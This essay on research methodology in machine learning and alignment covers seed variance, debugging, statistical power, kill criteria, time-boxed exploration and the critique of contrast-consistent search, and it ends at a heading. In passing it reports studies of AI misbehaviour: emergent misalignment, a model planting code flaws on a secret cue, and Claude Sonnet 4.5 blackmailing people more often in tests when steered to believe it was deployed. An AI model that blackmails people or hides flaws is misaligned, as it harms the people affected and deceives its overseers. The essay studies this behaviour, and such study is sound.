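The two researchers looking for planted flaws in code ended their project when their detector caught only 71% of the flawed programs, but they could not tell from that score why the detector had done badly.

A mistake in ordinary software often causes a crash or an obviously wrong answer, but machine-learning code usually keeps running. Training adjusts a network's numbers to reduce a measured error on whatever data the program supplies. If the code attaches half the labels to the wrong examples, training still finishes and a detector trained this way still gets a score. The bug lowers that score, but nobody knows what score a new method should get.

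At least seven explanations could account for the 71%.

| Explanation | How it might apply to the detector |
|---|---|
| Bug | The code matches each program with the internal activity recorded for the next one |
| Poor tuning | The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is too high |
| Bad data | Many of the "flawed" programs contain no working flaw |
| Too little scale | The model is too small to keep track of the flaws it plants |
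| Noise | The researchers had an unlucky run |
| Weak measure | The score treats harmless oddities as flaws |
| The idea itself | The model's internal activity contains no usable sign of a planted flaw |

A poor result can come from a bug, poor tuning, unsuitable data or a method that does not work. Several of these can be true at once, and fixing one may not change the score if another still lowers it. Most can be tested. For example, Google DeepMind's team retrained its sparse autoencoders on chat data to find out whether unsuitable data explained their poor results.

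### A reproduction that took eight months

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by rewarding it for good behaviour. In their method, a person compares pairs of short video clips of the agent. A network called the reward predictor learns from these choices to score behaviour, and the agent trains to earn high scores. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Matthew Rahtz describes rebuilding this system as a side project.

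Rahtz expected to need three months, which he thought was pessimistic, but he took about eight. Other commitments caused some of the delay, but getting the system to work in a supposedly simple environment also took four times as long as writing the first version.

The worst problem was with normalisation, which means rescaling data to a standard range. The agent and the reward predictor trained in separate loops, and Rahtz had forgotten to normalise the video images in the predictor's loop. He had also normalised the rewards incorrectly. Training failed for a couple of months, while the most obvious check, the predictor's accuracy, looked fine.

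He found the cause almost by accident. The agent learned much better when he gave it the difference between successive video frames instead of the frames themselves. He could have just kept the change, but he wondered why it helped so much in such a simple environment. Subtracting one frame from the next turns an unchanging background into zeros, which suggested a problem with the scale of the raw images.

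Rahtz missed another bug for several months because he ignored a small, unexplained decline in the program's speed. After he fixed a third bug, the agent stopped learning altogether, although the predictor's accuracy did not change. The predictor used two copies of the same network to process the two clips, and dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had been switching off different parts in each copy. Fixing a bug can therefore make results worse, perhaps because the program's other settings suited the bug.

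A training run could take ten hours, so testing the first explanation that came to mind used up a day. Rahtz made faster progress once he spent more time listing possible causes and ran fewer experiments. Before each run he asked himself how surprised he would be if it failed. If the answer was "not very", he imagined that it had failed, worked out the likely reason and fixed that first.

Rahtz knew from the original paper that the method could work, so he had good reason to suspect his own code. A researcher testing a new idea has no such assurance, and could reach the end of a three-month time-box with a broken program and conclude that the idea was bad.

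### Random seeds and small details

Training involves random choices, such as a network's starting values. A number called the random seed determines them, so changing the seed shows how much of a result is luck. Near the end of his project, Rahtz reran settings that had worked before and found that they succeeded only one time in three. At that rate, three runs in a row would all fail 30% of the time, and a researcher would need eight runs for a 95% chance of at least one success.

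Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' averages differed so much that a standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016, as if the runs came from two different algorithms. Most of the 126 possible splits would show a smaller difference, but someone who has only five runs cannot know whether they are typical.

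Poor tuning can make a working method look as if it does not work. In the same study, the PPO algorithm scored 2,790 on a hopping task with a small network and 61 with a larger one. The choice of code also mattered. Three published implementations of another algorithm, TRPO, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running task with the same settings.

PPO is a refinement of TRPO. Both algorithms limit how far each training step can change the agent's behaviour, and people generally credited PPO's better results to its new way of enforcing that limit. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues noted that the standard PPO code also contained nine other changes, such as rescaling rewards, which the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out. They tested both algorithms with and without these changes, training at least 80 agents for each average.

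| Algorithm | Walking task | Hopping task | Humanoid task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with similar details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

Without the details, PPO and TRPO are never more than 99 points apart. Adding the details raises the score by 132 to 557 points. On the humanoid task, someone who compared plain TRPO with standard PPO would have dropped TRPO, although it scored higher than PPO once it had similar details. The comparison with details on both sides slightly favours TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of details but used the standard ones for PPO.

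### The same problems in language models

These experiments used small networks and simulated robots, but language models have similar problems. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) gave nine small models the same mathematics tests 20 times each, changing only the seed used to generate answers. The standard deviation between runs was 5 to 15 percentage points. One popular test has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Running the same model on different hardware changed its score by up to 8%.

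Several teams had reported that reinforcement learning improved one of these models. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the gains were within the chance variation in the original model's scores. Gains from training on worked examples held up better. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging scores over at least ten runs on small tests, which takes far less computing than training a model ten times.

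Training also adds noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an experiment in which five copies of a model received the same further training with different seeds. In the most extreme case, their harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. But the extra training made the models more harmful in every case, so one run would have shown the direction of the effect, though not its exact size.

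A single run can be misleading when the effect is subtler. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models for this effect, using two seeds for each. Two models showed it with both seeds, and three more showed it with only one. A team that ran one of those three models only once could have reported either a replication or a null result, depending on the seed.

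Scale, tuning and measurement also affected the result. Only models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) showed the effect consistently. It usually appeared late in training, so a shorter run could have ended before it appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen because they gave interesting results, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

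Some researchers now check for these problems routinely. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports averages over three seeds and repeats its main analysis with different thresholds for calling an answer misaligned. The rates changed with the threshold, but the overall pattern did not. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence," and the same applies to a bad result from a single unlucky seed.

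### An order for the checks

A team should start with quick checks that could make the later ones pointless. Running a program with 60 different seeds is a waste if the program has a bug.

A research team can begin by reproducing a known result with its own code. Henderson and colleagues recommend matching a baseline's published performance before comparing anything with it. Rahtz advises against writing a new reinforcement-learning algorithm for use inside a larger system, because when the system fails, nobody can tell which part is broken.

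Next, the researchers can train the detector on a tiny dataset. A detector with thousands of adjustable numbers should be able to memorise the correct labels for 20 programs. If it can't, the code probably has a bug or the learning rate is badly wrong. The researchers can also shuffle the labels and train again. The detector should then do no better than chance on new programs. If it does better, the answers are leaking into its input.

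Bugs can also make results look too good, as when correct labels leak into training. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) developed a way to train models without human labels and found that it worked about as well as training on the correct labels. They suspected that they had used the correct labels by accident. The result held up when they repeated the experiment on several datasets and then ran it from a new file that contained no labels, and one of them reproduced it with separate code. Teams tend to check disappointing results more carefully than pleasing ones, which biases their conclusions.

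Once the code passes these tests, the team can plant an effect that the method must find. The two researchers could add a fixed pattern to the recorded activity for every flawed program. If the detector misses a strong pattern, something is still broken. If it finds one, they can weaken the pattern until the detector misses it. They then know how small a signal the detector could have found, which makes a null result on the real data much more informative.

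Measuring a ceiling can reveal bad data. If the detector also receives the secret cue that makes the model plant a flaw, it should catch every flawed program, so a score of 85% would mean that some labels are wrong. Reading a few dozen of the detector's mistakes also helps, because a score alone may not show what is happening. In one of Henderson and colleagues' tasks, a simulated swimmer could earn a respectable score by curling up and flailing.

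The baseline and the new method should then get the same amount of tuning. Suppose the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the researchers try five equally good settings for the detector but only one for the baseline. The best of the five scores will, on average, be about 12 points above the detector's true mean through luck alone. Equal tuning removes this advantage, and fresh runs of the winning settings give a fairer estimate of their performance. Unequal tuning can just as easily favor the baseline, since one that other people have refined for years may beat a promising method that has had one afternoon of tuning.

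### How many runs are enough

Additional seeds come last because they take the most computing. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and δ the true difference between two methods. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs each method needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

If the standard deviation is 10 points and the true gain is 5 points, detecting the gain takes about 63 runs per method (2 × 7.85 × 100 / 25).

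Five runs per method would detect that gain only about 11% of the time, and the better method would have the lower average about 21% of the time. If the two averages were equal, the true difference could still plausibly be up to 15 points in either direction. Five runs are therefore too few to tell whether there is a gain of this size. Yet *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement-learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five or fewer.

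A team may not be able to afford 63 runs per method. Rahtz paid about $5 for each ten-hour run that trained an agent to play a simple video game. Comparing two methods would have taken 126 runs and cost about $630, when his whole project cost about $850. Most teams cannot afford to train a large language model 126 times.

Reducing the noise helps more than adding runs, because halving the standard deviation cuts the number of runs needed to a quarter. Suppose training contributes a standard deviation of 6 points and testing contributes 8, for a combined standard deviation of 10. Testing each trained model 16 times and averaging the scores lowers the combined figure to 6.3, so the team needs about 25 training runs per method instead of 63.

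A team can also decide that a gain of 5 points is too small to matter. If only a gain of about 20 points would justify the project, five runs per method are enough to detect it and can support a decision to stop. The two researchers needed 80%. If their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, a detector with a true average of 80% would score 71% or less about 18% of the time. One run was too few, and a handful more would have made the decision much safer.

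### A failure established by argument

Experiments can only make a bug or poor tuning a less likely explanation for a failure, but an argument can sometimes show directly that the reasoning behind a method is wrong. A good example in alignment concerns contrast-consistent search. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt, 2022) proposed it as a way to find what a language model represents as true without using labelled answers. If it worked, people could use it to catch a model writing something it represents as false, even on questions that no human can answer.

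The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions, one followed by "Yes" and the other by "No". It records the model's internal activity for each version and removes the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions. A probe, which is a very simple classifier, then turns each recording into a probability that the answer is true. Call these probabilities p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible:

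[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Burns and his colleagues reasoned that truth has this consistent structure and that few other features inside a model do.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind. Their first proof is short:

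1. Choose any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Imagine a probe that gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.
3. The first term of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is zero.
4. One of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the second term is zero as well.

The loss cannot go below zero, so a probe that detects an even number of letters scores as well as one that detects truth.

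The second proof covers probes that give less extreme probabilities. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". Subtracting each from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The sum is still 0.1 away from 1, so the first term doesn't change. The second term doesn't change either, once a small correction makes it treat probabilities near 1 like those near 0. Reversing a trained probe's answers on selected questions can therefore produce any set of answers with the same loss.

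The proofs rule out the main argument for the method, because they show that a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found what the model believes. More data, better tuning and more seeds cannot fix that. But the proofs show only that misleading probes exist in principle. A real probe may be too simple to represent most arbitrary properties, and training might still happen to favour probes that track the truth.

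Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the method finds in practice, using 50 seeds for each experiment. They took film reviews, added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and asked whether the review was positive. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

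Bad luck or missing information cannot easily explain these failures. A classifier trained on the correct labels, which served as the ceiling, did well in every experiment, so the model's activations contained the right answers. A standard statistical technique that ignores consistency made much the same predictions as contrast-consistent search, which suggests that the consistency loss contributed little. The results did vary by model. In one that had received extra training to follow instructions, the probes tracked Alice's opinion only after she had repeated it several times.

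Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar trouble. A capable model needs to represent many different people's beliefs to predict what they will write, and each person's beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own. Burns suggested there would be only a few such candidates, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect far too many for that, though neither side has proved its claim.

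### What researchers have tried since

Work in the wider research direction continued after the critique. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) tried to repair contrast-consistent search by grouping similar recordings and normalising each group separately, so that distracting features would stand out less. The label-free method of Wen, Ankner and colleagues instead searches for labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from each other. It matched training on correct labels in tests of truthfulness and mathematics, and helped train an assistant that did about as well overall as one trained with human labels.

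The method that Wen, Ankner and colleagues developed finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model, so it works when truth is one of them. When they defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model links a poem's quality to the sun.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of such methods under harder conditions, including a relative of the Wen and Ankner group's method that needs less computation. When a prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Combining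 several methods only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where there are no correct labels.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that if training feedback depends only on a system's behaviour, no training strategy is certain to produce an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. A system that says whatever human evaluators would judge to be true can earn the same reward as one that reports its own beliefs. Training may still produce an honest system, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal activity, such as contrast-consistent search.

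A team that wants to continue in this direction should be able to explain why its method would pick out the model's own beliefs over other consistent features. It can then test this in the first week by planting a distraction such as Alice's opinion. Good accuracy on ordinary datasets is not enough, since contrast-consistent search also achieved it.

### When to stop checking

Few projects end with proof that the method does not work, and a team can always think of one more bug to look for. The breakthrough model also applies to this search. Suppose the team thinks there is a 40% chance that a hidden fault explains its bad result. Each check takes half a day and has a 50% chance of finding the fault if it exists. Finding it would be worth ten days of ordinary work, after allowing for the chance that the method still fails once the fault is fixed.

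Suppose there is a 40% chance of a hidden fault, each check has a 50% chance of finding the fault if it exists, and finding it is worth 10 days. The first check then has an expected benefit of two days (0.4 × 0.5 × 10). If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden fault falls to 25%, then to 14% after a second clean check and 8% after a third. A fourth check would be worth about 0.4 days, less than the half day it takes, so the team should stop after three. If finding the fault were worth 40 days, the team should run up to five checks.

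The calculation assumes that each check can find faults the others missed. Rahtz could have measured his predictor's accuracy every day for two months without learning anything new. A different kind of check is more useful, and so is having a colleague write a short version of the program without looking at the original code.

The team should set a time limit for debugging and tuning and list the checks before starting, so that it doesn't make a new excuse for the method each time a check finds no problem. If the only remaining explanation for the failure is one it lacks the resources to test, such as the model being too small, the team can still stop, but it has shown only that the method fails at this scale.

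## Rules that working researchers use

When researchers can't calculate the right moment to stop, they rely on many rules of thumb, such as a time limit on debugging. The most detailed ones in alignment come from Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, he reports having mentored 50 junior researchers over three years and supervised more than 30 papers. Most of the papers were in interpretability, where he says results come back much faster than in other kinds of machine learning. He also helped write his team's rules, so their agreement with his own is not independent support for either.

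### Four stages of a project

*How I Think About My Research Process* divides a project into four stages.

| Stage | Goal | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Choose a problem | What do people already know about it, and what remains open? |
| Exploration | Gain information | Am I getting enough information per unit time? |
| Understanding | Find out whether a specific hypothesis is true | What am I learning, and is it relevant? |
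| Distillation | Reduce the findings to a few claims that would convince a sceptic | What could I be missing? |

Exploration might start from a vague question, such as what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat. It ends when the researcher can write down a claim and say what evidence would disprove it. One such claim is that chat models store a summary of the user's message at the end-of-message marker.

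Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring. They expect to have a hypothesis and an obvious next step, and feel bad when they have neither. But much of exploration is finding the right question, so lacking a hypothesis is normal at that stage and no reason to quit. Several days without learning anything is a better warning sign, and the first response should be to try a different kind of experiment.

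Lacking a hypothesis is more worrying in the understanding stage than during exploration, because the team is supposed to know what it is testing. If it can't name a result that would change its mind, more experiments are unlikely to help. Nanda accepts brief returns to exploration when a hypothesis turns out to make no sense. A team that keeps returning is still exploring and should limit its time accordingly.

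Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, suggests asking at every stage what the fastest way is to find out if a direction is doomed. He looks for the assumption that makes the project interesting and tests it with the quickest experiment he can think of. He also reviews his work at least once a week and sets goals for the whole project (months), its current part (weeks) and the immediate task (days). These levels can stop a researcher from overreacting to a failed task, which is usually a reason to try another experiment. A series of failed parts raises doubts about the project.

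Nanda warns that different researchers need opposite advice, because some stay in dead ends while others wait for a perfect opportunity or switch so often that they learn nothing. He tells readers to follow the advice that counters their weakness, which he thinks they probably know. They may know it less well than he assumes, because investing in a project can inflate a person's estimate of its chances of success.

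Nanda's scholars publish well, but this is weak evidence for his rules because he selects them from many applicants and supervises them himself. A better test would compare similar researchers who did and did not use the rules. If those who used the rules abandoned as many good projects as the others and finished no more work, that would count against his advice.

### The two-week time-box

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a procedure for exploratory projects, in which researchers follow their curiosity instead of working towards a fixed task:

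1. Start in a setting that is likely to be useful for several reasons, so that the project doesn't depend on one theory of what will matter.
2. Set the length of the exploration in advance. The team aims to see within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if there are no signs of life.
3. Pause at least once every few days to ask what the main idea is, whether anything interesting has turned up and which threads look most promising.
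4. At the end, look for a proxy task that shows the findings are real.
5. Discuss the results with someone outside the project.
6. If there is no proxy task after a genuine effort, move on. Anyone who still wants to continue should set a fixed length for the extension and extend only once.

Good settings include worrying behaviour in deployed models and the computations of models that reason at length. The team excludes toy models, very small language models and model organisms because researchers who explore them freely may end up studying quirks that don't generalise.

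The proxy task can come after the discovery. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, wanted to find out what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from and found that the two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders its approach. The base model could continue these sentences fairly well, which suggested that it could already reconsider its approach but didn't do so at the right times. To test this idea, they had the base model write the answers and occasionally used the reasoning model to make it backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The test was useful because the idea could easily have failed it.

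In reply to critics, the team says readers can treat the rule's deadline as a check-in and consciously decide to continue if they see progress or still have ideas. Few researchers run out of ideas, so a rule that let them continue whenever they had some left would stop almost nobody. The outside reviewer and the limit of one extension do more to prevent drift.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda justifies the deadline by saying that most possible research directions are not fruitful. The team also believes that many researchers persist too long, a view based partly on its own slow progress with sparse autoencoders in 2024. It describes several projects that passed its test but does not say how many it dropped. The deadline would be too short if other groups often succeeded with ideas that the team had abandoned after two weeks.

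As in the breakthrough model, the right length depends on how soon a sound project would show signs of life. Suppose a team starts with a 50% belief that its project is sound, and that signs are equally likely to appear at any time. If a sound project takes one week on average to show its first sign, two weeks without a sign reduce the belief to 12%. If it takes six weeks on average, the belief falls only to 42%. In the six-week case, a two-week limit would end 72% of sound projects, and extending the limit by two weeks would still end 51%. Google DeepMind accepts that slower work, such as designing new model architectures, needs a longer period.

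The team often recommends that less experienced researchers choose a tentative proxy task at the start, work on it for a few days and then reconsider it. It did something similar with the records of Gemini 3 Pro's training, and found the work much less productive before it had a goal. It also suggests that anyone who has finished several rounds of exploration without a confirmed finding should consider a project with a fixed task.

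### Exploring without a fixed goal

Jack Lindsey leads a team of five at Anthropic. They take an interesting question or behaviour and try things until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests shows how a target can mislead a team. The researchers started by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. The model then blackmailed people more often in their tests. An obvious target would have been to stop the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but several steering patterns did this without increasing blackmail, so a team with that target could have declared success too early. Aiming for more blackmail would have been worse, because the researchers wanted to measure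 accurately how often the model misbehaved.

Christina Lu worked for a month or two without a clear goal on her project about the Assistant character, which Lindsey supervised. The project would probably have failed a two-week test. For the resulting paper, *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to play 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity. That activity varied mainly along a scale from fantastical characters, such as a ghost or a bard, to characters like a consultant or a reviewer. The models' normal Assistant character was close to the consultant and reviewer end.

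Lu and colleagues then kept the activity from moving too far from the Assistant end. In two of the models, this reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts designed to make a model adopt a harmful character. Scores on four tests of ability did not fall. The researchers chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

Google DeepMind gives two reasons why Lindsey's team can safely relax the usual limits. Its members are among the first to examine new frontier models and have access to private data, so they are likely to find something interesting wherever they look. They also have unusually good research taste, which is the ability to judge which threads are worth following. The Google DeepMind team expects neither reason to apply to many of its readers.

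The first reason fits the Sonnet 4.5 work better than Lu's project, whose published experiments all used models that anyone can download. That leaves taste, which is hard to verify beforehand because people usually infer it from past successes, some of which may have been luck. But a junior researcher can rely on a supervisor's taste, so exploring for two months is a more reasonable bet with weekly advice from someone who has a record of such discoveries than without it.

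### Commitment in stages

Training programmes and funders can apply the same idea by committing a little at first and more after each review. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, does this most clearly in Nanda's part of the programme. The numbers below come from Nanda and, for the summer 2026 round, from Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*

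| Stage | Length | People |
|---|---|---|
| Trial research task | About 12 hours, 20 at most | All applicants |
| Exploration phase | 5 weeks, ending in a two-week sprint in pairs | About 32 |
| Research phase | 12 weeks | About 8 |
| Extension | 3 to 12 months | Optional for those in the research phase |

The early stages save the mentor more time than anyone else. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week during the research phase, which comes to six hours a week for eight people. Supervising all 32 this way would take 24 hours a week.

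The wider programme is similar but less selective in its later stages. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, that round lasted ten weeks, and fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through. They can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, which roughly 80% of applicants in recent rounds received. Fellows who work with Anthropic's mentors also get about a week at the start to try out projects and reduce their risks before stating their preferences.

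Nanda's sprint eliminates about three quarters of its participants, while the MATS extension review rejects about one applicant in five. MATS estimates that extensions account for about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme, so fellows and mentors still need their own rules for ending a weak project during the extension.

These reviews also select people more than projects. In one earlier round, eight to ten people who did not reach the research phase had sprint projects good enough to publish, and Nanda helped them write the papers. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page, Conmy will interview sprint participants whom Nanda doesn't take in the winter 2027 round, which offers some protection against missing such people. A funder that copies this system should decide separately whether to keep supporting the researcher and whether to continue the project.

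### Writing a kill criterion

A usable kill criterion states what the team will measure, what result it needs, when it will decide and who will judge. Suppose two researchers want to detect when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake even though it gives the right answer to a neutral question. They plan to train a probe on the chatbot's internal activity. Their baseline, a second model that reads the conversation, catches 60% of these answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The researchers could write:

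> We will stop developing the probe on 12 March unless it catches at least 60% of the answers in which the chatbot gives in to a user's mistake, while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of its other answers. We will average the results of five training runs, testing each on topics we did not use in training. If the probe catches between 55% and 60%, we may extend the deadline once, by two weeks. Priya, who does not work on the project, will decide whether we have met the condition.

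The criterion includes details that the researchers might otherwise choose after seeing the results. For example, a probe can do well on familiar topics by learning the topics themselves, so the criterion requires testing it on new topics.

The threshold depends on why anyone would use the probe. The probe needs far less compute than a second model, so it would be useful even if it only matched the baseline. A slower method would have to beat the baseline by enough to justify the extra compute.

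The researchers should also check how often the criterion would end a good project. Suppose the test contains 400 answers in which the chatbot gives in, and the score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between training runs. A probe that truly catches 65% of these answers would average below 60% over five runs about 6% of the time, and below 55% about once in a thousand attempts. With one run, it would score below 60% about 18% of the time.

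The date should leave the researchers time to look for bugs, for example by confirming a week earlier that the probe can find a signal they planted. If they find that many test labels are wrong, they should correct the labels and, if necessary, move the date. They should make and record these changes before they see the final score. Experiments suggest that targets set in advance reduce escalation, but they offer little protection if the team can quietly lower them afterwards.

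Priya only has to judge whether the result meets the condition, so she doesn't need to know the project well. In the Anthropic part of MATS, the primary mentor makes the main decisions about a project's milestones and is usually the person who proposed the project. That mentor understands the work better than an outsider would, but has a stake in it.

Researchers on an exploratory project don't yet have a score to use as a stopping criterion. They could instead agree to stop on 12 March unless by then they have a hypothesis about the chatbot and have confirmed at least one prediction that could have turned out false.

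### Objections to early stopping

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo criticised Google DeepMind's approach in a comment on its document. He expects that focusing on impact, comparative advantage and work that proves useful within ten years will steer people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories.

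The team replies that this might be true. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but agree that some researchers should do it. They expect that the field already has too much, because it is the work many researchers enjoy most. Another commenter argues that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Ngo accepts that such work might reduce the risk from AI, but thinks it would take luck. Neither side offers systematic evidence, and the examples of Newton and Darwin leave out researchers who failed.

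Ngo's objection is stronger against how the team chooses projects than against its time-box. Someone who must explain in advance how a question will help AI go well may never start on a deep one. The time-box requires only a prediction that could fail, which a researcher can make without a practical use in mind. But the time-box would still be too short for a theory that takes years to state precisely.

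David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, uses Galileo as an example in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). He says Galileo had no practical reason to point his telescope at the sky. A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he hoped to shed light on the great scientific debates of his time. Bau agreed and revised the text. Galileo also got feedback very quickly. He heard about the Dutch spyglass in June 1609 and was sketching the Moon that year, so his example supports the freedom to ask impractical questions more than the freedom to spend years without a result.

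*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the use of baselines. If interpretability methods have to compete with methods that never look inside the model, work survives because it beat the baseline, even if it produced no understanding. Google DeepMind avoids part of this problem by requiring projects that offer a new method to beat the alternatives, while those that offer an explanation mainly have to make correct predictions. However, the team values explanations for their own sake only when they are relevant to safety, so basic research on how current models work could still lose out.

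Another worry is that praise for cancelled projects discourages people from attempting anything with long odds. An anonymous contributor to *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations* was thinking of fields where expertise and relationships take years to produce results, while a commenter from AIM pointed to better uses of the same money and talent.

The contributor then argued that founders and funders may reasonably disagree. A funder can move its money to a better project, but the founders of a closed charity often take sought-after jobs that would have attracted excellent people anyway, so they may add little there. The same applies to an alignment researcher who leaves a project for a popular job at a large lab. In the rule pV > rT, r should therefore include only what the researcher would add beyond the next-best applicant, which makes continuing more attractive than it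 first appears.

Kill criteria can also account for projects that are unlikely to succeed but would be very valuable if they did. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of a result worth 40 months of ordinary work, and will need three more months of work after the planned deadline. By that deadline, half of the projects that will eventually succeed show an early sign of success, as do 10% of those that will fail. If no sign appears, the chance of success falls only to about 12%. Continuing is then worth about 4.9 months of ordinary work and takes three, so ending the project would be a mistake. If the team instead chose a deadline by which 90% of eventual successes show a sign, the absence of one would reduce the chance to below 3%. If three months of work still remained, continuing would be worth less than 1.2 months of ordinary work, so the team should stop.

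## Case report: Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was cutting back its research on sparse autoencoders after spending much of 2024 on it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team published the experiments behind the decision in an informal update. That December, the team described its mistakes in a longer document. One reader thanked Nanda for writing it, saying that most people pivot quietly.

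### What a sparse autoencoder does

Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers first tried to interpret models one neuron at a time, a neuron being a single unit that produces one number. But many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern spread across many numbers. If x is the full list of activations, then

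x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where each f is the direction for one concept and each a is how strongly that concept is present. Most of the a's are zero, because any one text involves only a few of the concepts a model knows.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find these directions without any labels. Its first half turns x into a much longer list z, whose entries researchers call latents. Its second half gives every latent a direction and adds up the active ones to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

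‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, which favours setting most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. For Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, an autoencoder might turn 2,304 numbers into 73,728 latents, with 80 to 320 of them active at a time.

Researchers then read the texts that activate a latent and work out what it stands for. Early autoencoders had latents for legal terminology and DNA sequences. Many people hoped that better autoencoders would produce a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, which they could search for signs of deception or hidden goals, including ones nobody had thought to look for.

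### Scores that did not measure usefulness

No one has a list of a language model's true concepts to check an autoencoder against, so researchers compared designs by their reconstruction error for a given number of active latents. Google DeepMind found several designs that lowered this error but could not work out what the improvement meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been impressive, but every real autoencoder left some error, and nobody knew how small it had to be before the tool could, say, reveal a hidden goal.

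Rewarding sparsity can make the latents less useful through what researchers call feature absorption. Suppose one latent responds to animals and another to dogs. On a text about a dog, the autoencoder can activate one fewer latent by adding the animal direction to the dog latent and leaving the animal latent at zero. This improves the sparsity score, but anyone who uses the animal latent to find texts about animals will miss the ones about dogs.

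Measuring the average interpretability of latents has a similar weakness. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which most latents each respond to one particular pair of words, while the few others do all the reconstruction in a way nobody can interpret. The average would still be excellent. They recommend giving more weight to latents that are active more often, which would expose the problem.

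### The test on harmful requests

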